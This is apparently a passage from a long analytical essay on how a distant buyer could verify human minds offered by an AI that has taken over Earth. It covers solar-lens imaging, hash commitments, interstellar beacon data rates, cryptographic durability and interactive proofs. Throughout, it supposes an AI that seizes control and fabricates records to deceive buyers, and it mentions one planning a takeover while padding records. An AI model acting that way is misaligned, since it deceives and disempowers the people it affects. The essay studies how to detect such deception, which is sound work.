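Turyshev (2026), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens*, simulated a one-metre telescope 650 AU from the Sun looking at a copy of Earth 30 parsecs (98 light-years) away. The Sun's gravity acts as a lens, projecting an image of the planet onto a patch of space 1.3 kilometres wide. From inside that patch, the planet's light appears as a ring around the Sun. The spacecraft measures the ring's brightness for half an hour at each point of a 128-by-128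 grid across the patch, which takes 341 days in total, and a computer then reconstructs the picture. The reconstruction recovered features about 230 kilometres across, or 200 kilometres with more light, which is the smallest size the grid could show.

In the simulation, Turyshev assumes that the instrument can separate the ring cleanly and determine the background light to better than one part in a million. It needs that precision because the Sun's glowing outer atmosphere sends the telescope about 77,000 photons for every one from the planet. The simulation also uses a simplified Sun and artificial clouds, and it doesn't test whether a spacecraft could get there or send back its data. Turyshev warns that recognizable shapes in the simulated image don't prove that individual features in a real mission's image would be genuine.

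Clouds may be the worst problem. In *Peeking under the clouds*, Toth (2025) ran a similar simulation of an Earth-like planet as it turned and orbited. With no clouds, the recovered map had a signal 1.9 times as strong as its noise. Cloud cover of 14% reduced this ratio to 0.8, and at about 70%, Earth's actual level, no meaningful map could be recovered. Turyshev proposes revisiting each point at the same stage of the planet's rotation and combining the clear views. His cloud tests, one of which assumed 25% cover, used 16 visits, which would take one spacecraft about 15 years. By his formula, getting as many clear views as in that test under 70% cover would take 40 visits and about 37 years. Several spacecraft could share the work, and Toth suggests that a fleet of 10,000 could capture the whole picture at once.

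Toth compares a slow scan to Louis Daguerre's photograph of a Paris street, taken in 1837 or 1838. The exposure lasted several minutes, so none of the traffic shows up. The only people visible are someone who stood still to have a shoe shined and the person shining it. A long scan averages out clouds in the same way, but it would also average out anything else that moves, including people.

The lens wouldn't help a distant buyer either. The projected image shrinks as the planet gets further away, and Earth's would be about a tenth of a millimetre wide for an observer a billion light-years away. The Sun's slight flattening blurs the image by up to several hundred metres, which would wipe out an image that small. Other stars would presumably have the same problem.

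### Seeing one person

Suppose an ally 100 light-years away wants to see Marta crossing a square in Porto on a clear day. It needs to separate details about a metre apart. For light of wavelength λ, a distance *d* and a detail of size *l*, the baseline is

$$B \approx \frac{\lambda d}{l} = \frac{(5.5\times10^{-7}\text{ m})(9.5\times10^{17}\text{ m})}{1\text{ m}} \approx 5.2\times10^{11}\text{ m},$$

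or about 3.5 AU. A single round mirror would have to be 22% wider, at 4.2 AU. A star's gravity can't do the job even in ideal conditions, because the finest detail that Turyshev's formula allows for the Sun is about 280 metres at this distance.

The ally must also catch enough light. Above the atmosphere, a square metre facing the Sun receives about *n* = 1.5×10²¹ visible photons a second. If it reflects a fraction *a* = 0.3 of them and scatters them as a matt surface would, a square collector that catches one photon per second needs sides of length

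$$s = d\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{an \times 1\text{ m}^2}} \approx 8\times10^{7}\text{ m},$$

or 80,000 kilometres. Starting instead from Turyshev's figure for the brightness of the whole Earth gives about 71,000 kilometres, which is close enough given the rough value for reflection.

One photon per second is too few to form a picture of a person. Marta would walk more than a metre before the second photon arrived, and she fills less than a square metre from overhead. To recognize her face, the ally would need her to be looking up and would have to resolve details of about a centimetre. That would require a baseline 100 times longer, at 350 to 420 AU, and a collector 100 times wider, at eight million kilometres on a side.

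Buildings are easier, because they are large and don't move. Osmanov (2023), in *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, calculated that telescopes 10 AU apart could make out a 10-metre structure from about 3,000 light-years away. To collect a million photons from it in an hour, the telescopes would have to be about three million kilometres wide. Osmanov thinks only a civilization using the entire energy output of its star could build them. From that distance, the civilization would see Earth as it was around 1000 BC, so it could see the pyramids but nothing modern.

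A buyer a billion light-years away is ten million times further off than the ally, and both requirements grow in proportion.

| To see a one-metre patch from | Baseline or mirror width | Side of collector for one photon per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years | 3.5 to 4.2 AU | 80,000 km |
| A billion light-years | 550 to 670 light-years | 0.08 light-years (about 5,300 AU) |

At a gram per square metre, the larger collector would weigh about as much as 100 Earths. The telescopes would have to record the light precisely enough to combine it across more than 500 light-years, and bringing their data together would take centuries. No law of physics rules this out, and a civilization with a hundred thousand galaxies could get enough material by taking planets apart. But it would have had to build the telescopes and aim them at Earth before it had any reason to care about Earth. The buyer would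 more likely have a few measurements of the planet as a single dot.

### What old light could confirm

A planet's light can show that it has life even when the planet appears only as a dot. Earth's air contains both oxygen and gases that react with it, a combination that is hard to explain without living things. Kaltenegger and Faherty say astronomers with instruments like ours could have recognized this for about a billion years.

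Industry would show up as a sudden change in the same air. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators, have almost no natural sources. Carbon dioxide is now rising about ten times as fast as it did in one of the most rapid natural releases in Earth's recent geological history. A series of measurements could also show nitrogen dioxide peaking around 1980 and the ozone layer thinning and then recovering. Sheikh and colleagues note that a stranger might take these changes for either reckless industrialization or a planned effort to remake the planet. In either case, the buyer could date the changes and compare the dates with the seller's story.

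A recording like this would support the claim of typicality only a little because, like an untouched Earth, it would rule out only the fraud in which the seller invented the entire species. Suppose the buyer starts with a 20% chance that the minds are genuine, a 70% chance that humans lived but the seller invented these minds, and a 10% chance that there were never any humans. If the recording rules out the last possibility and fits the other two equally well, the chance that the minds are genuine rises to only 22%.

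Memories that matched the recording would add little evidence that a mind was real, because a seller with Earth's archives would know when the ozone layer recovered. The buyer would again need a detail that the seller had never known, such as a warehouse fire that left no trace in any surviving document. To find one, the buyer would need images sharp enough to show buildings, and would have to keep them secret from the seller.

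To check membership and identity, the buyer would need to know who lived on Earth and what they remembered, and reflected light carries almost none of that information. People spend most of their lives indoors, and Marta spent her working day under the roof of a bus. An ally with a four-AU telescope might see the bus run on schedule for years without learning who drove it. Old light can't be used to check integrity or exclusivity either.

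Leaked radio signals carry names and voices, but detecting a signal is much easier than reading it. The telescopes in Sheikh and colleagues' estimates detect a phone network by averaging its signal for an hour, which erases the content of the calls. A receiver at the same distance would need about 50,000 times the collecting area to follow the signal as it arrived. It would then have to separate and decode millions of overlapping, mostly encrypted calls. A distant buyer would have a better chance of reading a message sent on purpose, in a strong beam and a form meant to be read.

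## Records sent or sealed before contact

The most useful message people could beam into space before a takeover might be a fingerprint of their records, which is a single number computed from them. A buyer that received it could later check whether the seller's records were the same ones. The fingerprint would take up 32 bytes, however large the records were.

### Fingerprints and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, gives 256 bits. Changing one letter of Marta's diary changes about half of the bits, in a way that nobody can predict. There are more possible diaries than fingerprints, so some different diaries must share one, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. A forger could attempt this in two ways:

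- To find a collision, the forger looks for any two pieces of data with the same fingerprint and is free to choose both. Brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ tries for a 256-bit fingerprint.
- To find a second preimage, the forger needs new data that matches a fingerprint already fixed for other data. This takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries.

A commitment uses a fingerprint to fix data without revealing it. Marta adds a random string *r* to her diary *m* and publishes

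$$c = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where *H* is the hash function and the bars mean that she joins the two together. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the diary from *c*, and binding if Marta can't later pass off a different diary as the one she committed to. She opens it by revealing *r* and *m*, and anyone can then recompute *c*. The random string protects predictable data. Without it, a snoop could recover a date of birth by hashing every date in the past century.

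One fingerprint can also cover many records through a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle invented in 1979. Suppose there is one record for each of eight billion people. A computer hashes each record together with its position in the list, then repeatedly joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, and after 33 rounds only one is left, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. This last fingerprint, called the root, depends on every record. The process takes about 16 billion hashes, which an ordinary processor could do in an hour or so once it had read the records.

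To prove that Marta's record belongs to the tree, the seller supplies the record and the neighbouring fingerprint at each of the 33 levels. The buyer hashes the record, then hashes the result together with each neighbouring fingerprint in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The 33 fingerprints take up 1,056 bytes, and the buyer needs none of the other records.

### Why the date needs a witness

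A fingerprint doesn't show when somebody computed it. The seller could invent eight billion records, build a tree over them, and date the root to the year before the takeover. To rule this out, the buyer needs evidence outside the seller's control that the root existed by that year.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes two schemes for proving that a document existed by a given date. In both, the client submits only a fingerprint of the document, so the document stays private. In the first, a time-stamping service builds part of the previous client's certificate into each new one. To backdate a document, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already held. In the second, the fingerprint determines, in effect at random, which *k* people must sign and date it. If a fraction *p* of people would lie, the chance that all the chosen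 signers are liars is *p*ᵏ. With ten signers and a tenth of people lying, that chance is one in ten billion.

After the takeover, *p* is 1, because the seller holds every certificate and can sign for everyone. Haber and Stornetta's company began printing a weekly fingerprint in the *New York Times* in 1995, but the seller would own every surviving copy of the newspaper and could print new ones.

Signed-provenance schemes fail for the same reason. In the best-known standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program attaches a statement of where a picture came from and how it was edited, then signs the statement with a secret key. A recognized authority certifies the key. The signature is useful as long as the authorities are honest and the keys stay secret. A seller who controlled the cameras, the authorities and the time-stamping servers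 could sign an invented photograph of Marta with a real camera's key and give it any date.

A radio signal that left Earth before the takeover is better evidence, because the seller cannot overtake or change it. The signal has to define the hash function as well as carry the hash. If the buyer had only 256 unexplained bits, the seller could invent a "hash function" that turned its fabricated records into those bits. A compact definition of SHA-256 might take two kilobytes.

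### Proposals to send a message

*Plan E for AI Doom*, a forum post in which E stands for extinction, considers what would still be worth doing if an AI were certain to wipe people out. One suggestion is to broadcast a self-explanatory record of humanity "until the last switch flips". The message would say that people are sentient and want someone to reconstruct them. It would also list principles they claim to follow, such as refusing blackmail, and might describe how their attempts to align the AI had failed. The post rejects tablets in the desert, seeds on the Moon and probes to nearby stars because the AI could reach them all. It also expresses a wish to offer aliens some kind of verification but gives no method. A fingerprint would provide part of that verification.

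In *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (2025), James Miller and Alexey Turchin propose sending aliens a warning about such an AI. Existing equipment such as NASA's Deep Space Network could send it during quiet periods. They suggest aiming at Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, because they think nearby aliens probably know about Earth already and distant ones would have longer to prepare before the AI reached them. They also hope to influence the AI, which would have a reason to treat its creators well if aliens promised to treat it better in return.

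Readers of both posts doubted that anyone would receive the message. One commenter on *Plan E for AI Doom* guessed that present technology could reach a few targets between a thousand and a million light-years away, with the AI's probes arriving only a few years after the message. Another thought that even 10,000 light-years was optimistic, since neither side would know where to point. A third worried that the nearest expanding civilization might be up to two billion light-years away when the signal reached it, but suggested that such a civilization could build enormous receivers. This commenter asked language models how much data $10 million and two years of broadcasting could deliver, and got answers that varied wildly but were usually around 100 gigabytes. Someone else did a similar exercise and concluded that the broadcast would need a large share of the world's power. On Miller and Turchin's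 post, a reader asked how much energy it would take to broadcast in every direction at once.

The short head start is a bigger problem for a warning than for a fingerprint. Aliens who receive a warning a few years before the probes arrive may not have time to act on it. A fingerprint is equally good evidence even if it arrives only one day before the probes, provided that someone records it and keeps the recording safe.

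### How much a beam can carry

The other objections depend on numbers, which are easy to work out. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, until the telescope collapsed in 2020, had a power of about one megawatt. Its dish concentrated the beam about 20 million times, which gave it an effective power of 20 terawatts. Let *P* be the effective power, *A* the receiver's area, *d* the distance, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature that describes the receiver's noise. Claude Shannon's theory of communication then limits the data rate to

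$$R \le \frac{PA}{4\pi d^2\, kT \ln 2}.$$

With a square-kilometre receiver 1,000 light-years away and noise of 20 kelvin, the limit is

$$\frac{(2\times10^{13}\text{ W})(10^{6}\text{ m}^2)}{(1.12\times10^{39}\text{ m}^2)(1.91\times10^{-22}\text{ J})} \approx 93 \text{ bits per second}.$$

A fingerprint would therefore take about three seconds to send, the definition of the hash function about three minutes, and 100 gigabytes about 270 years. An ordinary Deep Space Network uplink, at the 420 gigawatts estimated earlier, could send about two bits per second, so the fingerprint would take a little over two minutes. Real equipment would be somewhat slower.

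The rate falls with the square of the distance, so a billion light-years costs a factor of a trillion.

| Distance and receiver | Best rate | Time for a fingerprint | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light-years, 1 km² | 93 bits per second | 3 seconds | 270 years |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light-years), 1 km² | 1 bit in 19 hours | 200 days | 1.7 billion years |
| A billion light-years, 1 km² | 1 bit in 340 years | 87,000 years | 270 trillion years |
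| A billion light-years, 15,000 km on a side | 1 bit in 48 seconds | 3.4 hours | 1.2 million years |
| A billion light-years, a million km on a side | 93 bits per second | 3 seconds | 270 years |

(These figures again ignore cosmic expansion and the gas that smears radio signals.)

Sending 100 gigabytes in two years takes about 12,700 bits per second. A receiver a billion light-years away would have to be about 12 million kilometres on a side, which is far smaller than the galaxy-sized arrays the commenter imagined. The transmitter's electricity would cost perhaps $2 million, but a new dish like Arecibo's would cost far more than $10 million. So the 100-gigabyte figure is possible only if someone has built such a receiver and is listening.

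The sceptics are right about broadcasting in all directions at the beam's strength, which would take 20 terawatts of actual transmitter power, about as much as the whole world uses. But a fingerprint is short enough to send slowly. In theory, a 1.7-megawatt transmitter without a dish could deliver one within a year to every square-kilometre receiver within 1,000 light-years. The signal would carry only one bit every 34 hours, so nobody would notice it unless they already knew what form to look for.

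The aim of a transmission is harder to judge. Arecibo's beam covered a twenty-millionth of the sky. It would be about 0.9 light-years wide after 1,000 light-years, enough to cover one star, and about 2,200 light-years wide at Andromeda, enough to cover a great many stars. After a billion light-years it would be 900,000 light-years wide. A galaxy drifting sideways at 300 kilometres a second moves about a million light-years in the time the beam takes to travel that far, so the beam could miss a particular galaxy, though it could hardly miss a civilization that held 100,000 galaxies.

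Such a civilization might still not be listening. If it checked each patch of sky for radio signals once every thousand years, it would have about a 1% chance of hearing a broadcast repeated for ten years.

Lasers need less power than radio but must be aimed more precisely. A one-megawatt infrared laser with a perfect ten-metre telescope would deliver one photon every two and a half days to a square kilometre a billion light-years away, compared with one radio bit every 340 years. The beam would be only about a hundred light-years wide when it arrived, so the buyer would need receivers spread densely through its galaxies to catch it.

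### Who makes the commitment, and when

A buyer that has received a root can confirm that the matching data existed when the signal left Earth and that nobody has changed them since. The data could still be false, because Marta could have committed to a diary full of lies. A seller could also commit to a thousand versions of Marta and open whichever one suited the buyer, so the buyer should insist on a single root for the whole catalogue.

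| Who commits, and when | What an opened commitment shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the takeover | The record existed before the seller took control | Whether the record is true, and whether the mind contains anything beyond it |
| The seller, soon after the takeover | The seller fixed the data long before it met the buyer | Whether the seller invented the data at the time |
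| The seller, just before contact | The seller has not changed the data during the sale | Almost everything else |

Commitments people made before the takeover are the most valuable, but an AI that was already planning a takeover could have added invented people to the tree while humans were still nominally in charge. A buyer would have more confidence in a root from before any AI could have done this, or in several roots from institutions that didn't share data.

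A seller could make its own commitment soon after the takeover by beaming a root towards places where buyers might live. This would stop it from saving work by fabricating records only when buyers ask for them, because it needs all the records to compute the root.

Even an honest seller couldn't do this for everyone at once. On the earlier estimates for present-day equipment, scanning eight billion brains would take about 750,000 years using as much power as the whole world uses now. Fabricating eight billion lives with simplified neurons would take about 5,500 years at the same power. For 1,000 minds, scanning would take about a month and fabrication about six hours. A very early root could therefore cover only a sample, and a dishonest seller could have invented that sample in time.

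A commitment made just before contact is much weaker, but a buyer should still ask for one before it reveals any private recordings of Earth. Otherwise the seller could edit the minds to match the recordings.

### What people could commit to today

Nobody has scanned a whole human brain in full detail, so the records in a tree built today would have to be partial traces such as genomes, medical scans, letters, videos and voice recordings. UK Biobank, a British medical study, has already sequenced the genomes of about 490,000 volunteers and scanned the brains and other organs of around 100,000 of them with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

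A genome would be a good check on a preserved brain, because the buyer could sequence the tissue and compare. It would be a weak check on a digital mind, because genes fix only a small part of a brain's wiring and the seller could attach any genome to the file. A brain MRI would confirm the pattern of folds on the brain's surface, but a typical scan only distinguishes details down to about a cubic millimetre. The piece that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped was about that size and contained 150 million synapses, so many very different minds would fit the same scan.

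The buyer also depends on the seller to open these commitments, because it has the root but not the records. If the seller has lost Marta's diary, nobody can open that part of the tree. If the seller still has the diary, it could have built a mind to fit, so the buyer couldn't tell from a match whether the mind was the original or a reconstruction.

The tree would still limit what the seller could fake. If it covered everyone alive, the buyer could demand a valid opening for each mind. The seller could then no longer invent a bus driver who had never existed, and it would run out of names after eight billion. This would stop it from fabricating an endless supply of people like Inês for compassionate buyers to rescue. But the seller could sell reconstructions of real people, or attach invented minds to real people who had left few traces.

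People could go further by committing to something that exists only in their heads. Suppose Marta picks words at random from a list of 7,776, memorizes them, hashes them on an offline computer and destroys the computer. She sends out only the hash. A faithful record of her brain would contain the phrase, so the buyer could ask the mind to recite it and check the answer against the hash. A seller that had only her letters and videos wouldn't know the phrase.

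The phrase would have to be long. Ten words give about 129 bits. Today's Bitcoin-mining chips use about 15 joules per trillion hashes, and at that efficiency a seller could try every ten-word phrase with the energy the Sun gives off in half a minute. Twenty words give about 258 bits, which makes guessing the phrase as hard as inverting the fingerprint.

Even then, a correct answer proves only that the seller got the phrase from Marta, perhaps by questioning her before she died. Suppose a genuine record would give the phrase 90% of the time, since people forget things, and a fabricator would have obtained it 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 18, which would raise a buyer's estimate that the record is genuine from 20% to 82%. No trace in an archive the seller inherited could provide evidence nearly as strong.

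### Whether a fingerprint would last

The proof has to survive for hundreds of millions of years, against a seller that could spend much of that time attacking it. Brute force alone could break short fingerprints. At the efficiency of today's mining chips, finding a collision in a 256-bit hash would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 13 seconds. A seller limited to the world's present power supply would need eight million years to generate that much energy. So a 256-bit fingerprint could bind the seller soon after the takeover, but once the seller had harnessed a star, it could prepare two catalogues with the same root.

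Collisions don't help a seller forge records to match honest people's commitments, because the seller didn't choose those fingerprints. It would need a second preimage, and the 2²⁵⁶ tries to find one would use about ten million times as much energy as all the stars in 100,000 galaxies give off in a billion years. Better computers could remove much of that margin. Quantum search would cut the steps to about 2¹²⁸, although it gains less than ordinary search from being split among many machines. A 512-bit fingerprint would remove most of this risk, and at a distance of 1,000 light-years it takes only three seconds longer to send.

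Mathematical shortcuts are more worrying, because nobody can calculate how likely they are. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a symmetry in the lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) on which HAWK is built. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had not settled whether anyone could find one. The project took about 60 hours and $100,000. The attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

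The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the BLAKE hash functions, notes that HAWK-512 was meant to have 128 bits of security and now has at most 108, and possibly as few as 81. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

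Signatures already in use may also be vulnerable. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Filippo Valsorda, an engineer quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. C2PA accepts signatures that use these curves. If Valsorda is right, a forger might be able to sign old photographs without stealing any keys.

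A break in a signature scheme is little evidence that hashes are weak, because the two depend on different things. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains the difference in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Public-key schemes, including signatures, need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction, hard in the other, and has a secret trapdoor. Only a handful of structured problems are suitable, and a clever observation about the structure can weaken a whole scheme. Symmetric ciphers have no trapdoor, so their designers can make them as messy as they like.

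Aumasson extends the argument to hash functions. BLAKE3 is essentially a long series of simple bit operations and additions, and each type of operation disrupts the patterns that would make the other easy to analyse. He is confident that language models will not find a practical collision in BLAKE3 or SHA-3, but he makes an exception for hashes with an algebraic structure, such as Poseidon.

The results so far mostly fit this picture. Anthropic reports only limited gains, of less than a factor of ten, against existing attacks on Poseidon and on an older hash, SHA-1. Human progress on SHA-256, which has 64 steps, has also been slow:

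- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, extended collision attacks from 31 steps to 37, the first such advance in 12 years.
- Collisions that anyone can actually compute reach only 31 steps, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*.
- Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, extended preimage attacks, which recover data from its fingerprint, from 45 steps to 47. These attacks are theoretical.

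But hash functions do fail. Researchers found collisions in MD5 in 2004, 12 years after its publication, and in SHA-1 in 2017, after 22 years. Finding preimages has proved much harder. Anyone with a laptop can now produce MD5 collisions, but the preimage attack on full MD5 that Guo and colleagues improved is still theoretical. This gives a buyer another reason to trust fingerprints sent by honest people over those made by the seller.

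All of this evidence concerns attackers far weaker than the seller. Nobody has proved that any hash function is hard to invert, and doing so would also settle the P versus NP problem. Websites can switch to a new standard, but nobody can replace a fingerprint that has already left Earth. A sender could guard against this by sending several fingerprints of the same data, each from an unrelated hash function, so that a forger would have to find one false record that matched them all.

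### Other ways to fix a record in time

#### Sending the data

If people send the actual records, the proof doesn't depend on a hash function, and the buyer can question a mind about them without asking the seller to open anything. But at 93 bits per second, sending one megabyte about each of 1,000 people would take 2.7 years, and doing the same for everyone would take about 22 million years.

These records would help most if nobody kept a copy. If people transmitted 1,000 private interviews and then erased them, the contents would survive only in the signal and in the participants' memories. A fabricator would have to guess what they said, unless the AI had been listening. A buyer who had the interviews could then check any interviewee the seller offered against them, but could not use them to judge anyone else.

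#### Commitments that rely on the speed of light

In 1999 the physicist Adrian Kent showed how to make a commitment that relies on the speed of light instead of a hard mathematical problem. A simpler version, which came later, uses two distant sites with a station from each side at both. The seller's stations share a secret random string *a*. To commit to a single bit, the seller follows these steps:

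1. At the first site, the buyer's station sends a fresh random string *b*.
2. The seller's station replies at once with *a* if the bit is 0, or with *a* and *b* combined by a bitwise exclusive-or if the bit is 1.
3. At the second site, the seller's other station opens the commitment by announcing the bit and *a*, before light from the first site could have arrived.
4. The buyer's stations later compare notes.

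To change the bit, the seller's second station would have to announce a false *a* that made the first reply look right, which requires knowing *b*. It can't have received *b* yet, so it would have to guess a string of a few hundred bits, with a negligible chance of success.

Without further exchanges between the stations, the commitment lasts only as long as light takes to travel between them, so stations a light-year apart give at most a year. A 2016 experiment used such exchanges to keep a commitment going for 24 hours with stations a few kilometres apart. The method can't authenticate anything from before the takeover, because the buyer had no stations near Earth then. It could commit the seller to a fixed catalogue during the sale, even if the seller had broken every hash function.

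#### Proofs that time has passed

A seller can also show that its records are old without any outside witness. It hashes the root of its hash tree, hashes the result, and repeats this for as long as it likes. Each step needs the output of the one before, so a million computers can't finish the chain any sooner than one. A proof of sequential work, which Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan introduced in 2013, lets the buyer check the chain without repeating a calculation that took millions of years. The seller adds extra links between distant steps and commits to all the results in a second hash tree. Steps are then picked at random by the buyer or chosen using a hash of the second tree's root, and the seller reveals the results of those steps and of the steps that feed into them. If the seller had skipped a substantial part of the work, a few hundred checks would almost certainly expose it.

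Bitcoin's proof of work is different because it shows how much computing someone has done, not how long it took. Miners have performed very roughly 10²⁹ hashes so far. At the efficiency of today's chips, a seller could repeat them all with the energy the Sun gives off in a few billionths of a second, so it could fake a Bitcoin ledger with almost no effort.

A sequential proof shows how many steps were computed, and the buyer has to convert that number into time by estimating the speed of the seller's fastest possible computer. At ten nanoseconds a step, a billion years is about 3×10²⁴ steps. A computer a thousand times faster would finish them in a million years. At the extreme, if logic gates were the size of atoms, signals crossed them at the speed of light, and each hash needed about a thousand gates in a row, the same chain would take only about 30 years. The buyer's best estimate is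 probably the speed of its own fastest machine, though a more advanced seller might have a faster one.

If the buyer accepts the estimate, the proof is as strong as a root that the seller broadcast soon after the takeover. It shows that the seller didn't make up the minds after learning what this buyer wanted. But a fabricator that invented its people early and started the chain the same day could produce an equally good proof.

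## Questioning the minds and inspecting the seller

A buyer with no old recordings of Earth and no fingerprint sent before the takeover can still examine the minds, and perhaps the seller. It can question the minds about each other, ask the seller for a proof, or demand to read the seller's code and memory. It might also find somebody else who knows what happened on Earth.

### Cross-examining the minds

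Millions of people share memories of the same events, so a forger has to keep a huge amount of testimony consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who explained in 1946 why agreement can be such strong evidence. He imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". There are a vast number of false stories they could tell, so several false witnesses would hardly ever pick the same one by chance.

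Suppose the buyer asks ten of Marta's passengers what stopped the bus one morning, and there are 1,000 equally plausible answers. If real passengers remember correctly only half the time, all ten give the right answer about once in 1,000 tries. If the seller invented each passenger's memories separately, the probability that all ten agree is (1/1,000)⁹, or 10⁻²⁷. Agreement is therefore about 10²⁴ times more likely if the passengers are real.

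The best questions are about small details. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved that, on the usual definition of independence, agreement between independent witnesses cannot establish a story if none of them has any credibility alone. Laurence BonJour had claimed that it could, and Huemer has since become dissatisfied with that definition. Two independent reports multiply the odds of a story by their likelihood ratios, and if neither report has any credibility alone, both ratios are 1 and the odds stay the same. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that the result does not apply when the witnesses agree on incidental details. So the buyer should ask about the colour of the dog in front of the bus as well as whether the bus stopped.

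Perfect agreement would be suspicious, because real people forget and misremember. Their mistakes also have a pattern. Two passengers who talked about the dog afterwards may both remember the same wrong colour, while a stranger at the back remembers a different one. A careless forger might give everybody the right answer or scatter the mistakes at random. A buyer that has never met a human doesn't know how often people misremember such details, but it could still check whether friends tend to share mistakes. As with random digs on Earth, checking enough randomly chosen events would probably expose even a rare error by the forger.

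None of this catches a seller that generates everyone from a single invented history. If Inês and her neighbours grew up in the same simulated Porto, they all saw the same simulated dog. They gossiped about it and forgot it as real neighbours would, so even their mistakes are realistic. Lewis's argument applies only to independent witnesses, and these all depend on the seller's simulation. Philosophers raise a similar objection to the theory that coherence justifies beliefs, since for any coherent set of beliefs there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. The buyer can establish that the minds share a past, but not that it took place on Earth.

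Passing cross-examination is therefore stronger evidence that the minds are real if more fabricators would be careless. If the buyer thinks that cross-examination would catch 30% of fabricators and that real minds always pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That raises a 20% chance that the minds are genuine to 26%. The seller can also avoid most of the test by offering only people who never met, so the buyer should ask for whole neighbourhoods.

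### Proofs by questioning

In computer science, an interactive proof lets a verifier with very little computing power check the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier asks the prover random questions. An honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

A commenter on Scott Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* describes how someone could convince a colour-blind person that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. The other person then says whether they were swapped. Somebody who saw no difference would have to guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. So 20 correct answers would convince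 the colour-blind person that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference themselves.

Aaronson's example is a man who claims he can never lose at chess when he plays White. Onlookers couldn't try every possible game before the end of the universe, but they can convince themselves with a short series of random questions, using a method discovered in 1990. The method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the man gives a false polynomial, a random point will almost certainly expose the difference. To hide it, he must lie about a slightly simpler question, and this repeats until the question is simple enough for the onlookers to check themselves. Such proofs work for every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long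 time.

Two provers can prove even more if they can't communicate. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, compared them to suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and whom the police then question in separate rooms. For example, suppose two provers claim that they can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match:

1. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries on either side.
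2. It asks the second prover for the colour of just one of those countries, also picked at random.
3. It rejects the claim if the first prover's colours match each other, or if the two provers disagree.

If no such colouring exists, the second prover's answers must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. The first prover has to give that pair different colours, so the provers disagree about at least one of the two countries. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching them each time. After 2,000 rounds, their chance of surviving is less than 1 in 20,000. (This assumes that the provers share no entangled quantum particles, which can help in some games of this kind.)

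A buyer could easily keep two minds apart by running them on separate computers, but the seller could give both the same consistent false history beforehand. Ben-Or and colleagues also let their suspects prepare as much as they like. Their method still works because it tests mathematical claims, and a false one has no consistent set of answers to prepare.

In an interactive proof, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes it, the prover tries to convince the verifier that some *x* belongs to a set *L*. Here *x* would be Marta's record and *L* the records of people who lived on Earth. The buyer would need a mathematical definition of *L*, but logic doesn't determine who lived on Earth, so somebody would have to supply a list. These proofs become useful with a trustworthy list, such as a root that people broadcast before the takeover. Some are zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns only that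 the claim is true. The seller could then prove that Marta's record was on the list before the buyer had paid to see it.

#### Proving how a mind was made

The closest technical work on proving a mind's past concerns neural networks. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for ways a developer could prove what data had produced a model. The developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved at several points in training. The verifier can rerun a few stretches of training to check that each copy leads to the next. Another test needs less computation and relies on the fact that a model is usually best at predicting the data it has just seen. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, though Choi and colleagues don't claim that the methods are provably secure.

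Without constraints, a developer could easily fake such a history by claiming that training started from a model identical to the finished one. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to fix the random starting point and the order of the data in advance. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a cheat would then have to commit, before the finished model exists, to a false history that ends in that model.

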